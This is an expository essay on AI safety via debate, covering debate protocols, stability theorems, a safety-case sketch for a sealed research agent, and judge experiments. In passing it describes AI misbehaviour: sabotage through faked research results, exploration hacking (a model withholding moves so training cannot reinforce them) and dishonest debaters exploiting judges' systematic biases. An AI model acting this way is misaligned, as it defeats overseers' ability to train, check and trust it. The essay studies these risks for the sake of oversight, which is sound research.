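Alice now has to pick a sub-claim on which Bob is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. She will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by one percentage point. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth of a point. A debater can now legitimately object that there is a flaw somewhere in the argument, an objection that failed in the physics debates.

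The theorem is that for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who needs not too much more computation than she does and whose estimates she can't distinguish from the truth on average. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely. Whenever Alice has a test that distinguishes his estimates from the truth, the proof corrects the estimates against that test, and a limited number of corrections is enough.

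Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not that training would produce him. His size also grows with 2³ᑫ. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts.

### Sound arguments that lose

Bob's freedom to be unsure can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before, as if exactly one sub-claim were false and he didn't know which. His estimates are consistent with each other, and they put the probability of the main claim at zero. Alice knows he is wrong, but only by one percentage point on each sub-claim, so she gains little by exposing him. To the judge, this debate looks like the one in which she was bluffing. The protocol rejects her argument in both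 cases, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it has to, because it can't distinguish them.

Alice can win reliably only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most a ρε chance of changing. When 100 sub-claims must all hold, ρ is 100, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each can add up to certain failure.

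If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answers to its sub-claims, she ends with a net gain whatever Bob does. Eventually Bob's false estimates are checked against the human judge's answer, or he switches to true ones and contradicts himself. Because the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, Alice then gains more than she has lost so far. Bob does not need stability to defeat a false argument, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. The founders likewise wanted debaters to be able to leave a question unanswered rather than get it wrong.

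The guarantee for trained debaters is weaker, because it covers the average over many questions, and its conditions are strict. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice is guaranteed to answer more than 95 per cent of questions correctly only if her arguments are unstable on at most one question in 25,600 and she lacks the answers to the sub-claims no more often than that.

Requiring stability also excludes many arguments. If a mathematical proof has 100 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 100. In 2018 Irving and colleagues used a proof thousands of pages long to show how little a judge needs to understand. An argument of that kind no longer qualifies unless somebody finds a more stable way to make it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs in Lean for mathematical sub-claims and use the new protocol for the fuzzier ones.

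The same difficulty arises outside mathematics, in the security of the hospital's software. If outsiders can type into 100 boxes, the program is safe only if it checks all 100. Adding a second safeguard behind each box does not improve stability, because its definition allows for errors that occur together. Suppose both safeguards fail on one box, chosen at random from the 100. Each safeguard then has only a 1 per cent chance of failing, but an outsider can always get in.

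Alice can try to build a case from overlapping evidence instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to writing enough tests to show that a program is probably correct, even if Bob doubts each individual test. Programmers already do this, but relying on overlapping evidence can replace the original question with an easier one. For example, one of the paper's stable claims is that most scientific studies support a certain drug, which is not quite the claim that the drug works.

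In Lakatos's terms, stability is a case of lemma-incorporation. The proof that Alice succeeds breaks down when Bob can hide a large error among many small ones, and stability rules out exactly that case. So the theorem gives a reason for excluding the arguments it leaves out, whereas doubly-efficient debate gave none for excluding the recursive debates it abandoned.

### The error in the first theorem

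This condition was corrected after publication. According to a footnote in the version of 23 July 2026, the main theorem of an earlier preprint contained an error caused by the definition of stability. The old definition used conditional probabilities, such as the chance that one sub-claim is wrong given the answers to others, while the new one uses marginal probabilities, the chance that a sub-claim is wrong when nothing is known about the rest. The two can differ greatly. If exactly one of 100 sub-claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, each has a 1 per cent chance of being false, but that chance rises to 100 per cent for the last sub-claim once the other 99 are known to be true.

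Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake after about a year, repaired the theorem and became co-authors. Lakatos wrote that finding a mistake in an informal proof can take as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and sometimes decades.

One of Lakatos's rules for mathematicians can be used to test whether redefining a term to save a theorem is an ad hoc₁ change. According to *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), mathematicians should check whether a concept that came out of one proof also occurs in the proofs of other theorems, because such a concept may be of basic importance.

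Stability passes this test. The corrected definition is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used and had linked to how many places a randomised checker must read in an untrusted proof. A condition that served only to rescue one theorem would be unlikely to match a known quantity from a neighbouring field. The equivalence also led to a new protocol.

### Two thirds of the papers

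*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* followed later in 2026, written by four people who had all worked on the corrected paper. Its protocol does not call for estimates from Bob.

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and says yes or no to each. Under a rule that both sides accepted beforehand, these answers must lead to her main answer.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to mistakes in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
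3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.
4. At the bottom the human judge answers, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

Li and colleagues imagine an AI system that has carried out a study in the social sciences and defends one of its statistical assumptions. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, agree that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If her main claim is false, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of the 66 must be lies. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a lie is at least 17/66, or about 26 per cent. When Alice claims two thirds of the papers, this chance is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 for any number of papers. After 17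 such checks, the chance that Bob has missed every lie is less than 1 per cent.

Now suppose Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support her. A single lie is enough to create a false majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, he only has to show that the verdict depends on one paper, and Alice then loses even if all 50 do support her.

Bob calculates the sensitivity by giving each sub-claim a weight. Any set of mistakes that would change the verdict must weigh at least 1 in total, and the sensitivity is the smallest sum of all the weights that meets this condition. For the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, so the sensitivity is about 3.9. Each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main answer is false, her false sub-answers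 together weigh at least 1 out of a sum of at most ρ, so he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

Checking whether one paper is correct may require another debate, and so on down the tree. The chance of catching Alice in one run through d levels is then at least 1/ρᵈ, whereas a full search would have to visit qᵈ leaves.

| Levels (d) | 4ᵈ (claims of two thirds) | 50ᵈ (claims of 50 out of 99) | 99ᵈ (all the leaves) |
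|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 2,500 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 125,000 | 970,299 |

An honest Alice with a suitable tree wins every time, so the organisers can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. With three levels and ρ = 4, 293 debates have a 99 per cent chance of exposing a false answer. If each leaf takes two minutes to judge, judging these debates takes less than ten hours, compared with more than 32,000 hours for the whole tree.

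The new protocol's guarantee applies to every question, not just to the average. In July, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but the new protocol shows that it is not. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each side does best by being honest whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy for defeating a dishonest Alice depends on hers, but here he follows the same instructions against every opponent. The protocol handles exactly the same problems as its predecessor, those with stable arguments.

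### Are the later repairs ad hoc?

Neither prover-estimator debate nor its successor is ad hoc₁ as mathematics. Prover-estimator debate gave a class of recursive debates its first guarantee against obfuscation, and its successor strengthened that guarantee.

Experiments are needed to tell whether they are ad hoc₂, meaning that their new content goes unconfirmed, and both papers are purely theoretical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the debaters different roles, asking Bob for explicit probabilities and updating him several times for each update of Alice. Researchers could test whether any of this reduces obfuscation. The work is too recent for the lack of results to count against it, but it has had no success yet either. Irving, a co-author of the prover-estimator paper, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "we don't have a good solution to this problem".

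The third kind of ad hoc change is the hardest to rule out for the sensitivity protocol. The protocol follows the programme's guidance in that it helps the honest side and leaves the judge as limited as before. But the founders expected debate to work because lying is harder than refuting a lie, which makes a capable opponent valuable. Under the sensitivity protocol, Bob no longer needs to be good at spotting lies. Li and colleagues point out that he only has to know how Alice's argument fits together, not which of her answers are right. A program that can solve the weighting problem and draw random numbers could take his place. If the protocol works in practice, that will be good evidence that people can check a sturdy argument by sampling it, but much weaker evidence that AI systems can find each other's mistakes.

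Lakatos had another test for work that makes no empirical predictions, and he applied it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted a shift to a different problem if the new one was at least as interesting as the original. He called the shift degenerating if people ended up solving less interesting problems or, in the extreme case, only problems they had created themselves.

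Obfuscation came up when people argued about physics, so it is not a problem of that sort. The change in examples is more worrying. They went from long proofs and transit systems in 2018 to majorities of published papers in 2026. This shift is a real loss if most questions that need oversight resemble the hospital's 100 input boxes, where one failure decides the outcome, but neither paper estimates how many do.

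### A limit on every protocol of this kind

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open whether the stability condition was necessary. Li and colleagues answered this for a large family of protocols by proving a lower bound on the number of questions that any protocol in the family must put to the human-judgment oracle. They consider a tree with d levels in which every claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves contain the same question. Bob is honest, and he and the judge can see the whole tree and talk to Alice as much as they like. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, they must still put at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions to the oracle. With three levels and 90 per cent reliability, that is 52 questions if ρ = 4, and 100,000 if the tree is made of 50-out-of-99 claims.

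The proof starts with a case in which Alice is telling the truth. If Bob and the judge check only a few leaves, there must be some set of leaves that they rarely check but that would overturn the verdict if the answers there were different. Changing the human answers on that set reverses the correct verdict, but Bob and the judge will usually see the same answers as before and give the same verdict.

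The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge answers only one question but Bob has to work through the entire argument.

The condition added by lemma-incorporation may exclude harmless cases, as the ban on holes excluded a cube that obeys the formula. The result also answers this worry, because it shows that within this model delicate arguments are hard to check and cleverer rules would not make them easy.

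### Whether the black box belongs to the core

The bound holds only if human judgment is a black box, which Bob and the judge can query but not inspect. All earlier theoretical work on debate made the same assumption, and Li and colleagues conclude that researchers must relax it to make further progress.

They have a precedent in complexity theory. A checker with little computing power can verify any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single powerful but untrusted prover, if the checker can work with the formula behind the claim and not only ask for its value. Li and colleagues doubt that this method will carry over, because somebody would have to "read the code" of human judgment, but they don't rule out milder changes. For example, researchers might assume that a person who prefers essay A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. Two answers would then imply a third, and the lower-bound proof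 could no longer rely on changing human answers one leaf at a time. Real readers sometimes violate this assumption, so it would need testing.

The black box fits better in the protective belt than in the hard core, as an idealisation like the debaters with unlimited computing power. There is a case for placing it in the core, since every theorem in this line of work depends on it and it let theorists include human judgment without having to define it. But the core is the claim that people can judge small steps reliably, which could be true whether or not anyone understands how they do it. Lakatos also identified a core by what researchers refuse to give up, and Brown-Cohen, who worked on all three repairs, co-wrote the paper that proposes giving up the black box.

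A more radical change could still damage the core. Developers might train a model to predict human verdicts and let the debaters argue about the model's code, which they can read. Such a debate could establish what the model would answer about line 212 of the hospital's software, but somebody would still have to check that a person who read the line would agree. Without that check, the supervision would no longer rest on human judgment.

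## Assumptions about the judge and about training

If developers replace human judges with a model that predicts their verdicts, the supervision depends on how closely the model matches people. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute list a close match among the assumptions that debate needs. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, their paper, sets out the argument a company would have to make before relying on a system trained by debate. Such an argument, called a safety case, gives reasons and evidence that a system will do no serious harm in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet, and they do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

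They break one top claim into smaller claims until each rests on some piece of evidence. They also list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. They have thus identified much of the programme's protective belt themselves, including where they expect problems.

### A research agent in a sealed data centre

The imagined system is a slightly superhuman AI that does research for an AI company. One copy advises the staff but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. They don't ask it questions that involve value judgments. The main danger is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

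The top claim is that this system will not cause an unacceptable outcome. Four claims support it:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game well.
2. Debaters who play well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps training the system.
4. A few errors cannot cause a disaster.

To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure called M, which lays out every argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human judge at the end of every branch. M would take too much computation to run, so debate has to reproduce its answers with far less, and those answers have to be true.

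| Assumption | Evidence it would need | What a failure would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Good debaters of realistic size exist | A proof | Belt (the protocol) |
| Training finds them | Theory about real training methods, and evidence that the debaters explored enough | Belt (the training method), or the search premise if every method fails |
| Debate reproduces M | A proof, and a reason to expect stable arguments | Belt (the protocol) |
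| Trees of small steps lead to the truth | Theoretical arguments and attempts to find exceptions | Decomposition premise |
| People's shared errors are rare enough | Trial debates with known answers | Judgment premise |
| The simulated judge matches people | Tests of the judge model, including its ability to deceive | Belt (the judge model) |
| Training continues to work in use | Checks on how often the company updates every copy | Belt (the deployment) |
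| A few errors are harmless | An analysis of how sabotage could happen | Belt (the setting) |

The fourth row contains a setback, because prover-estimator debate does not expose a debater who uses one term in different senses in different branches, as might happen in the physics debate about the iceberg. Cross-examination does expose this, so the repair for obfuscated arguments gave up the benefit of an earlier repair. Lakatos wanted a new theory to keep the successes of the one it replaced. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine the two repairs. They also worry that researchers know some truths only through intuition acquired from many examples and could not defend them step by step, a problem that changing the protocol would not help with.

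*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI alignment researchers have borrowed safety cases from engineering but used them to justify systems after building them, whereas engineers use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This would be a serious fault in a case that a company relied on, but it matters less in a sketch whose main use is to identify missing research.

### Why shared errors do not average out

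Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones, though the difference is easy to miss in a test. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in a fifth of debates, the honest side still wins 80 per cent of them, so training rewards honesty, but a little more slowly than with a perfect judge.

Now suppose the judge is wrong whenever the dishonest debater uses heavy jargon and right otherwise. At first this happens in a fifth of debates, so the judge's accuracy is again 80 per cent. But the dishonest debater wins only when it uses jargon, so training teaches it to use jargon every time, and collecting more verdicts only makes it learn this faster. Unless its opponent learns to expose the trick, the judge's accuracy falls to zero.

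Larger juries can be wrong more often. If an argument fools 60 per cent of people, a majority of three randomly chosen jurors will get it wrong 65 per cent of the time. With seven jurors the figure is 71 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. If the argument fools only 40 per cent of people, larger juries are more reliable. Voting therefore helps only with arguments that fool less than half the population, and a trained debater has a reason to look for arguments that fool more than half.

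At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* in March, the institute's Konstantinos Voudouris presented the finding that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge. The published summary gives no experimental design or figures, so it is evidence that the danger exists but not of how large it is. Voudouris also wrote a paper on "judge hacking" with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) say the judge-hacking paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and gives theoretical grounds for thinking that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

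### Detective stories and juries

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study at Brown University, measured the effect of such biases on people. The researchers had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tricks: anchoring the judge on early information, adding length, committing logical fallacies, or using jargon. The side using the trick sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

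On average, a trick moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Whether a shift of this size would make training reward dishonesty depends on how often the honest side wins plain debates. A gain of 8.6 percentage points would leave the dishonest side winning 48.6 per cent of debates if the honest side had won 60 per cent, but 53.6 per cent, enough for training to reward dishonesty, if the honest side had won 55 per cent.

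The study may overstate how well tricks work in a debate, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent could expose the trick as a real opponent is supposed to. It may also understate the danger, because they searched only mildly for tricks that work. They kept a rewritten debate if it swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the trick and none away from it, whereas a debater could search over a million rounds of training.

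Carro and colleagues tested juries, mostly with AI judges. They instructed copies of one model to start from a true or a false general belief about a topic, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Increasing the jury from three copies to seven did not reliably improve the majority's verdict. When seven copies discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 8.6 per cent of the time. In juries of different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time.

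This supports the idea that having varied jurors matters more than having many. But Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so we can't tell which change helped. They also used instructions to give the judges their beliefs, and an AI judge that is told to be wrong may not resemble a person who is sincerely mistaken.

AI judges can fail in ways that human judges may not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in some pairings the judge checked claims far less often once a critic had joined the debate, and treated the critic's speeches as testimony. Developers could respond by replacing that judge model. This would change the programme's protective belt, because the people the model stands in for may still judge well.

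### Steering around the bad questions

In May 2025 Irving published a post called *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The safety-case sketch, which he co-wrote, suggests that one way to avoid such errors is to let debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased.

For example, the chance that two of 23 strangers share a birthday is about 51 per cent, but most people think it unlikely. An honest debater who expects this mistake could block the question "does that seem likely?" and have the judge check the calculation instead. The second stranger's birthday differs from the first's with probability 364/365, the third's differs from both with probability 363/365, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives about 0.49, the chance that no two share a birthday. Each step is small enough to check without relying on the faulty intuition.

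Blocking leaves at least three problems. The debater has to know where people are biased, but may share the bias if it learned from human writing. There also has to be another route to the answer, which may not exist if the question is whether a piece of advice is kind. Finally, a dishonest debater could block the question that would expose it. If the attacker in a debate about the hospital's software wanted the judge to read line 212, the defender could claim that people are biased about database commands. Somebody would have to rule on that claim, and a human judge might be biased about it too.

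Blocking narrows the judgment premise. People need to be reliable only on enough small steps for an honest debater to build an argument from, rather than on every step. This change would be progressive if researchers could predict which questions debaters will block and then show that judges do better on the rest. If they blocked questions only after the judge had failed, they would be explaining the failures away.

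A single bias, such as the 8.6-point shift, therefore counts against the belt, because developers could still train the judges, vary the jury or let debaters avoid the bias. A failure would reach the core if people remained systematically wrong on important questions despite these measures and no other route was available. Nobody can yet recognise that situation, because nobody has determined how much systematic error is tolerable. Buhl and colleagues list this as one of their defeaters. They propose comparing judges' verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but note that the results might not carry over to questions without known answers.

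The institute's researchers have responded by studying the judge more closely. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues propose research on five weaknesses in human supervision, including biased judgment, limited attention and limited expertise. They still want to amplify human judgment rather than replace it, as Lakatos's negative heuristic predicts.

### Why a proof must work for any judge

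Treating human judgment as a black box also restricts the proofs that theorists can use. A proof about debate relativises if it still holds when every party can consult the same black box, whatever answers the box gives. A proof that depends on the box's inner workings does not apply when the box is a person. *The need to relativise in debate*, a June 2025 post that Irving co-wrote, argues that proofs about debate should relativise.

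The game of counting by halves passes this test because no step depends on how the box reached its verdict. If Alice and Bob use the game to settle how many of 1,024 essays are well argued, one essay is left after ten splits, and the judge consults the box about that essay.

Proofs that use arithmetic on formulas usually fail when the formula depends on a human's judgments. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A checker can then replace x with 5 and y with 7 and get 35. This result has no logical meaning, but such substitutions are useful because a false claim about a long formula will nearly always give a wrong number at a randomly chosen point. Complexity theorists use this technique to check a single untrusted prover. A human can judge any text a computer stores as zeros and ones, but if the checker replaces one of those digits with a 5,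 there is no corresponding text for the human to judge.

Without the formula, a checker with only one prover cannot verify some claims. Suppose the prover says that a box answers "no" to all of 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, but the box would answer "yes" to one of them. A checker who tries a million questions has almost no chance of finding it. The prover's messages don't help, because a liar can send exactly what an honest prover would have sent if there were no exception. In a debate, Bob names the exception and the judge asks the box that question. The requirement therefore favours proofs that rely on an opponent.

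Limiting the verifier's work does not make the opponent realistic. In a comment on two proof protocols, Irving notes that the verifier's work stays within a fixed polynomial limit while the provers do unbounded work in the background.

Unlike a box, a person may also answer differently depending on who asks or what came before. Theorists could include that context in the question, which would change the protective belt. If there were no context in which people answered reliably, the judgment premise would fail.

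### Whether training gets there

Even with a perfect judge, a theorem about debaters at equilibrium applies only once they reach one. At an equilibrium, neither debater can increase its expected reward by changing its policy. The safety case needs an approximate global equilibrium, in which no change of policy, however large, would help either debater much. Training may stop at a local equilibrium, in which no small change helps but a larger one might.

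Suppose Bob could win nine debates in ten with a certain counterargument, but tries it only once in ten million debates. Over a million training debates, he has about a 90 per cent chance of never using it. Training cannot reward a move that Bob does not make, so his scores level off as if he had nothing left to learn. Deliberately avoiding a move to prevent training from reinforcing it is called exploration hacking.

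Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. They do not know how to get them, but they suggest several approaches:

- Keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed, and see whether her reward falls.
- Sample a trusted model many times and use its best attempts to estimate how much exploration the debaters should manage.
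- Train a separate model to predict how much further exploration would gain.
- Look inside the network for signs that some additional training data would change the reward sharply.

The first test is the easiest to picture, but if Bob is the one holding back, he can keep doing so during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect researchers will need new methods for looking inside the models.

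They give little evidence that training could find the right equilibrium. They cite a result that computers can quickly solve games small enough to list every situation in a table, but concede that debate is not such a game. They call their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box for it empty.

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau presents this approach as a middle course between testing a model on sample questions and proving that it is safe on every input. Theorists prove that the optimum is safe, and experimenters collect evidence that training has reached it. The proofs and the evidence are not yet connected. Sequent, a non-profit whose founders include Irving and Pfau, calls the missing connection "reachable equilibria" and says that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe ones. It plans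 to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and to bring actual training closer to those assumptions.

Lakatos allowed researchers to start from a false model if they had a plan for replacing it, and this is such a plan. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that training by debate improved a system on mathematics tasks, but the plan's success would require more than such evidence, because a system can improve and still be far from equilibrium. If training failed to reach equilibrium, that would not refute the judgment premise, since the judge may have ruled correctly on every step. Researchers could blame the training method first. If no practical method worked, the search premise would be false, and the core would fail even if the human judge had made no mistakes.

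### Errors after deployment

A system that was honest in training may meet unfamiliar questions in use, or may have behaved well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues want debates to evaluate every answer and action during deployment, with regular retraining on the results. Leaving out constant factors, they suggest that the total loss compared with an aligned system could stay below

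ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate that remains at equilibrium.

The first term accounts for the delay before retraining corrects a new problem, and the second for errors that the debates miss. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1 per cent, the first term is ten times the second after 10,000 decisions. The two are equal after a million decisions, and the second is ten times the first after 100 million. More frequent retraining reduces only the first term, so over a long deployment the errors that the debates miss, including those from biased judges, matter most.

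Shared errors also weaken the claim that a few mistakes are harmless. Suppose sabotage requires ten errors in one run, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an average of one error. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in ten million. But an agent that has found a blind spot in the judge could make ten errors in one run out of ten and none in the rest. Its average would still be one error per run, but sabotage would succeed in one run out of ten.

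A company could respond by resetting the data centre more often or giving the agent less to do. Both changes affect only the protective belt, but they limit what the method can supervise. Buhl and colleagues write that the low-stakes assumption will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

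## What the programme predicted and what experiments found

Several assumptions in the safety case need evidence from experiments, and researchers have been running relevant ones since 2018. What counts as a novel prediction is open to dispute, but a prediction must at least be older than its test. Five meet that condition:

1. People who each see only part of a problem can together answer the whole question.
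2. A judge who hears two opposed debaters does better than one who hears a single persuasive adviser.
3. Judges become more accurate as the debaters become more skilled.
4. Training AI systems to win debates makes judges more accurate.
5. Longer debates let a judge settle harder questions.

The prediction about people who see only parts comes from Christiano's definition of HCH, posted in January 2016. The other four paraphrase the May 2018 debate paper by Irving and colleagues. Two of these, about an opponent and about longer debates, come from the paper's complexity results. Irving and colleagues also hoped that self-play would produce honest debaters about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures. All this describes nearly optimal play, so turning it into forecasts about ordinary debaters takes some interpretation.

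People who favour other approaches would not have made all five predictions. Someone who relies on ordinary human ratings has no particular reason to expect an opponent to help. Someone who thinks judges mainly need good explanations would expect a more skilled adviser to help them with or without an opponent. Debate researchers think a lone adviser who becomes more persuasive may do harm, because the same skill makes false answers more convincing. Weak-to-strong generalisation involves no opponent.

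The other predictions are less distinctive. Any manager who divides up work expects people who each see only part of a task to complete it together, and defenders of adversarial trials expected cross-examination to expose lies long before researchers trained AI systems to argue. Irving and colleagues themselves pointed to courts, where experts explain technical matters to judges and juries who lack their knowledge.

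### People who see only part of the problem

The amplification experiments of 2018 involved no people, and Ought's relay gave its participants too little time to be a fair test.

Ought came closer to the prediction in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the other steps, and said whether it was valid. Together the participants caught some arguments for false claims because those arguments contained an implausible step. But they often disagreed about the same step, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps. If each participant independently had a one in ten chance of rejecting a sound step, a sound argument of five steps would be accepted only 59 per cent of the time.

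The largest test came from OpenAI in 2021, when Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People giving feedback on a summary needed to read only the text it was made from. Other people, who had read the whole books, then rated the finished summaries from 1 to 7. About 5 per cent got a 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15 per cent got a 5. Many were closer to lists of events than to accounts of a story.

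This supports the prediction to a limited extent, because people who had never read a particular novel helped train a system that could sometimes summarise it well. But Wu and colleagues fixed the way of splitting in advance, and cutting a book into consecutive passages is about the easiest way to split a task. As one would expect, the method also misses connections between distant passages. A remark in chapter 2 may matter only because of something in chapter 30, and the person who checks the summary of chapter 2 cannot know that. The two edits to the hospital's software, which are harmless separately but dangerous together, pose the same problem. Most of the later experiments tested debate, in which only the AI systems need to find the relevant connection.

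### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The first test of debate appeared in the same paper as the predictions. Irving and colleagues wanted to study judges who are less capable than the debaters, but in 2018 few systems were better than people at anything that could be put into words. As a substitute for greater ability, they gave the debaters more information than the judge. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and the judge did not.

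The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. One debater named the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing non-blank pixels until they had revealed four or six in total, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels.

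| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar bound to its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures for the bound liar are impressive because an image counted as a success only if the honest side beat all nine possible lies about it. The last two columns also support the rule that debaters must keep to one line of argument, because a liar that could change its story did far better than one that could not.

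In most of the lies that succeeded, the dishonest debater passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that their rules were responsible, because the honest debater was not allowed to reveal blank spots. A blank spot where an 8 has ink would be the best proof that a digit is not an 8.

However, the experiment compared debate with randomly chosen pixels, not with a single adviser. Pixels chosen to support a claim may help the judge more than random ones, even without an opponent. To test the second prediction, the researchers would have needed an adviser who picked all six pixels and sometimes lied. The judge also had no prior opinions and could not be flattered or confused by words.

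### A story that the judge could not read

Later researchers still hid information from the judge but replaced pixels with text. They mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Only the debaters have read the passage.

In two studies with people in every role, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debate did not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In the first, people familiar with a passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who saw both arguments were no more accurate than judges who saw neither. Extracts that people had selected from the passage did help judges. In the second study, each side could also respond to the other, and the judges still did no better.

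A year later, debate worked on the same kind of question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let human debaters argue for several rounds and show the judge quotations from the passage. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in consultancy, where a single adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that debate helped with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

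By 2024 AI debaters were good enough to improve judges' accuracy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* that human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy with debate and AI judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Choosing the most persuasive of several possible speeches also raised the judges' accuracy, which fits the third prediction.

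The results for single advisers count against the explanation that judges improved only because they read more text or heard more competent speakers. In a talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that an earlier experiment had found the opposite trend for consultancy, with judges doing worse as the adviser became more skilled. He cautioned that the AI judge in that experiment believed the adviser about 90 per cent of the time.

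Consultancy scores poorly with such a gullible judge. If the adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the judge believes it nine times in ten whichever answer it defends, the judge is right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 per cent of cases. If the adviser could choose its own answer and was right 80 per cent of the time, the same judge would be right 74 per cent of the time. The size of debate's advantage therefore depends partly on whether the experimenters force the adviser to lie.

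Arnesen, Rein and Michael addressed the problem of the gullible judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They first trained a calibrated judge, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. They then trained language models to debate against themselves and measured each version's skill by how often it beat other versions. The judge became more accurate as the debaters' skill rose. According to Michael, debate was the only protocol they tested in which a stronger debater significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

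Experiments that hid the passage from the judge give good support to the predictions about an opponent, skill and training. The failures of 2022 do not cancel this support, because those debates were very short and their writers could not rely on a long exchange of quotations. But those failures do show that two opposed arguments are not enough by themselves.

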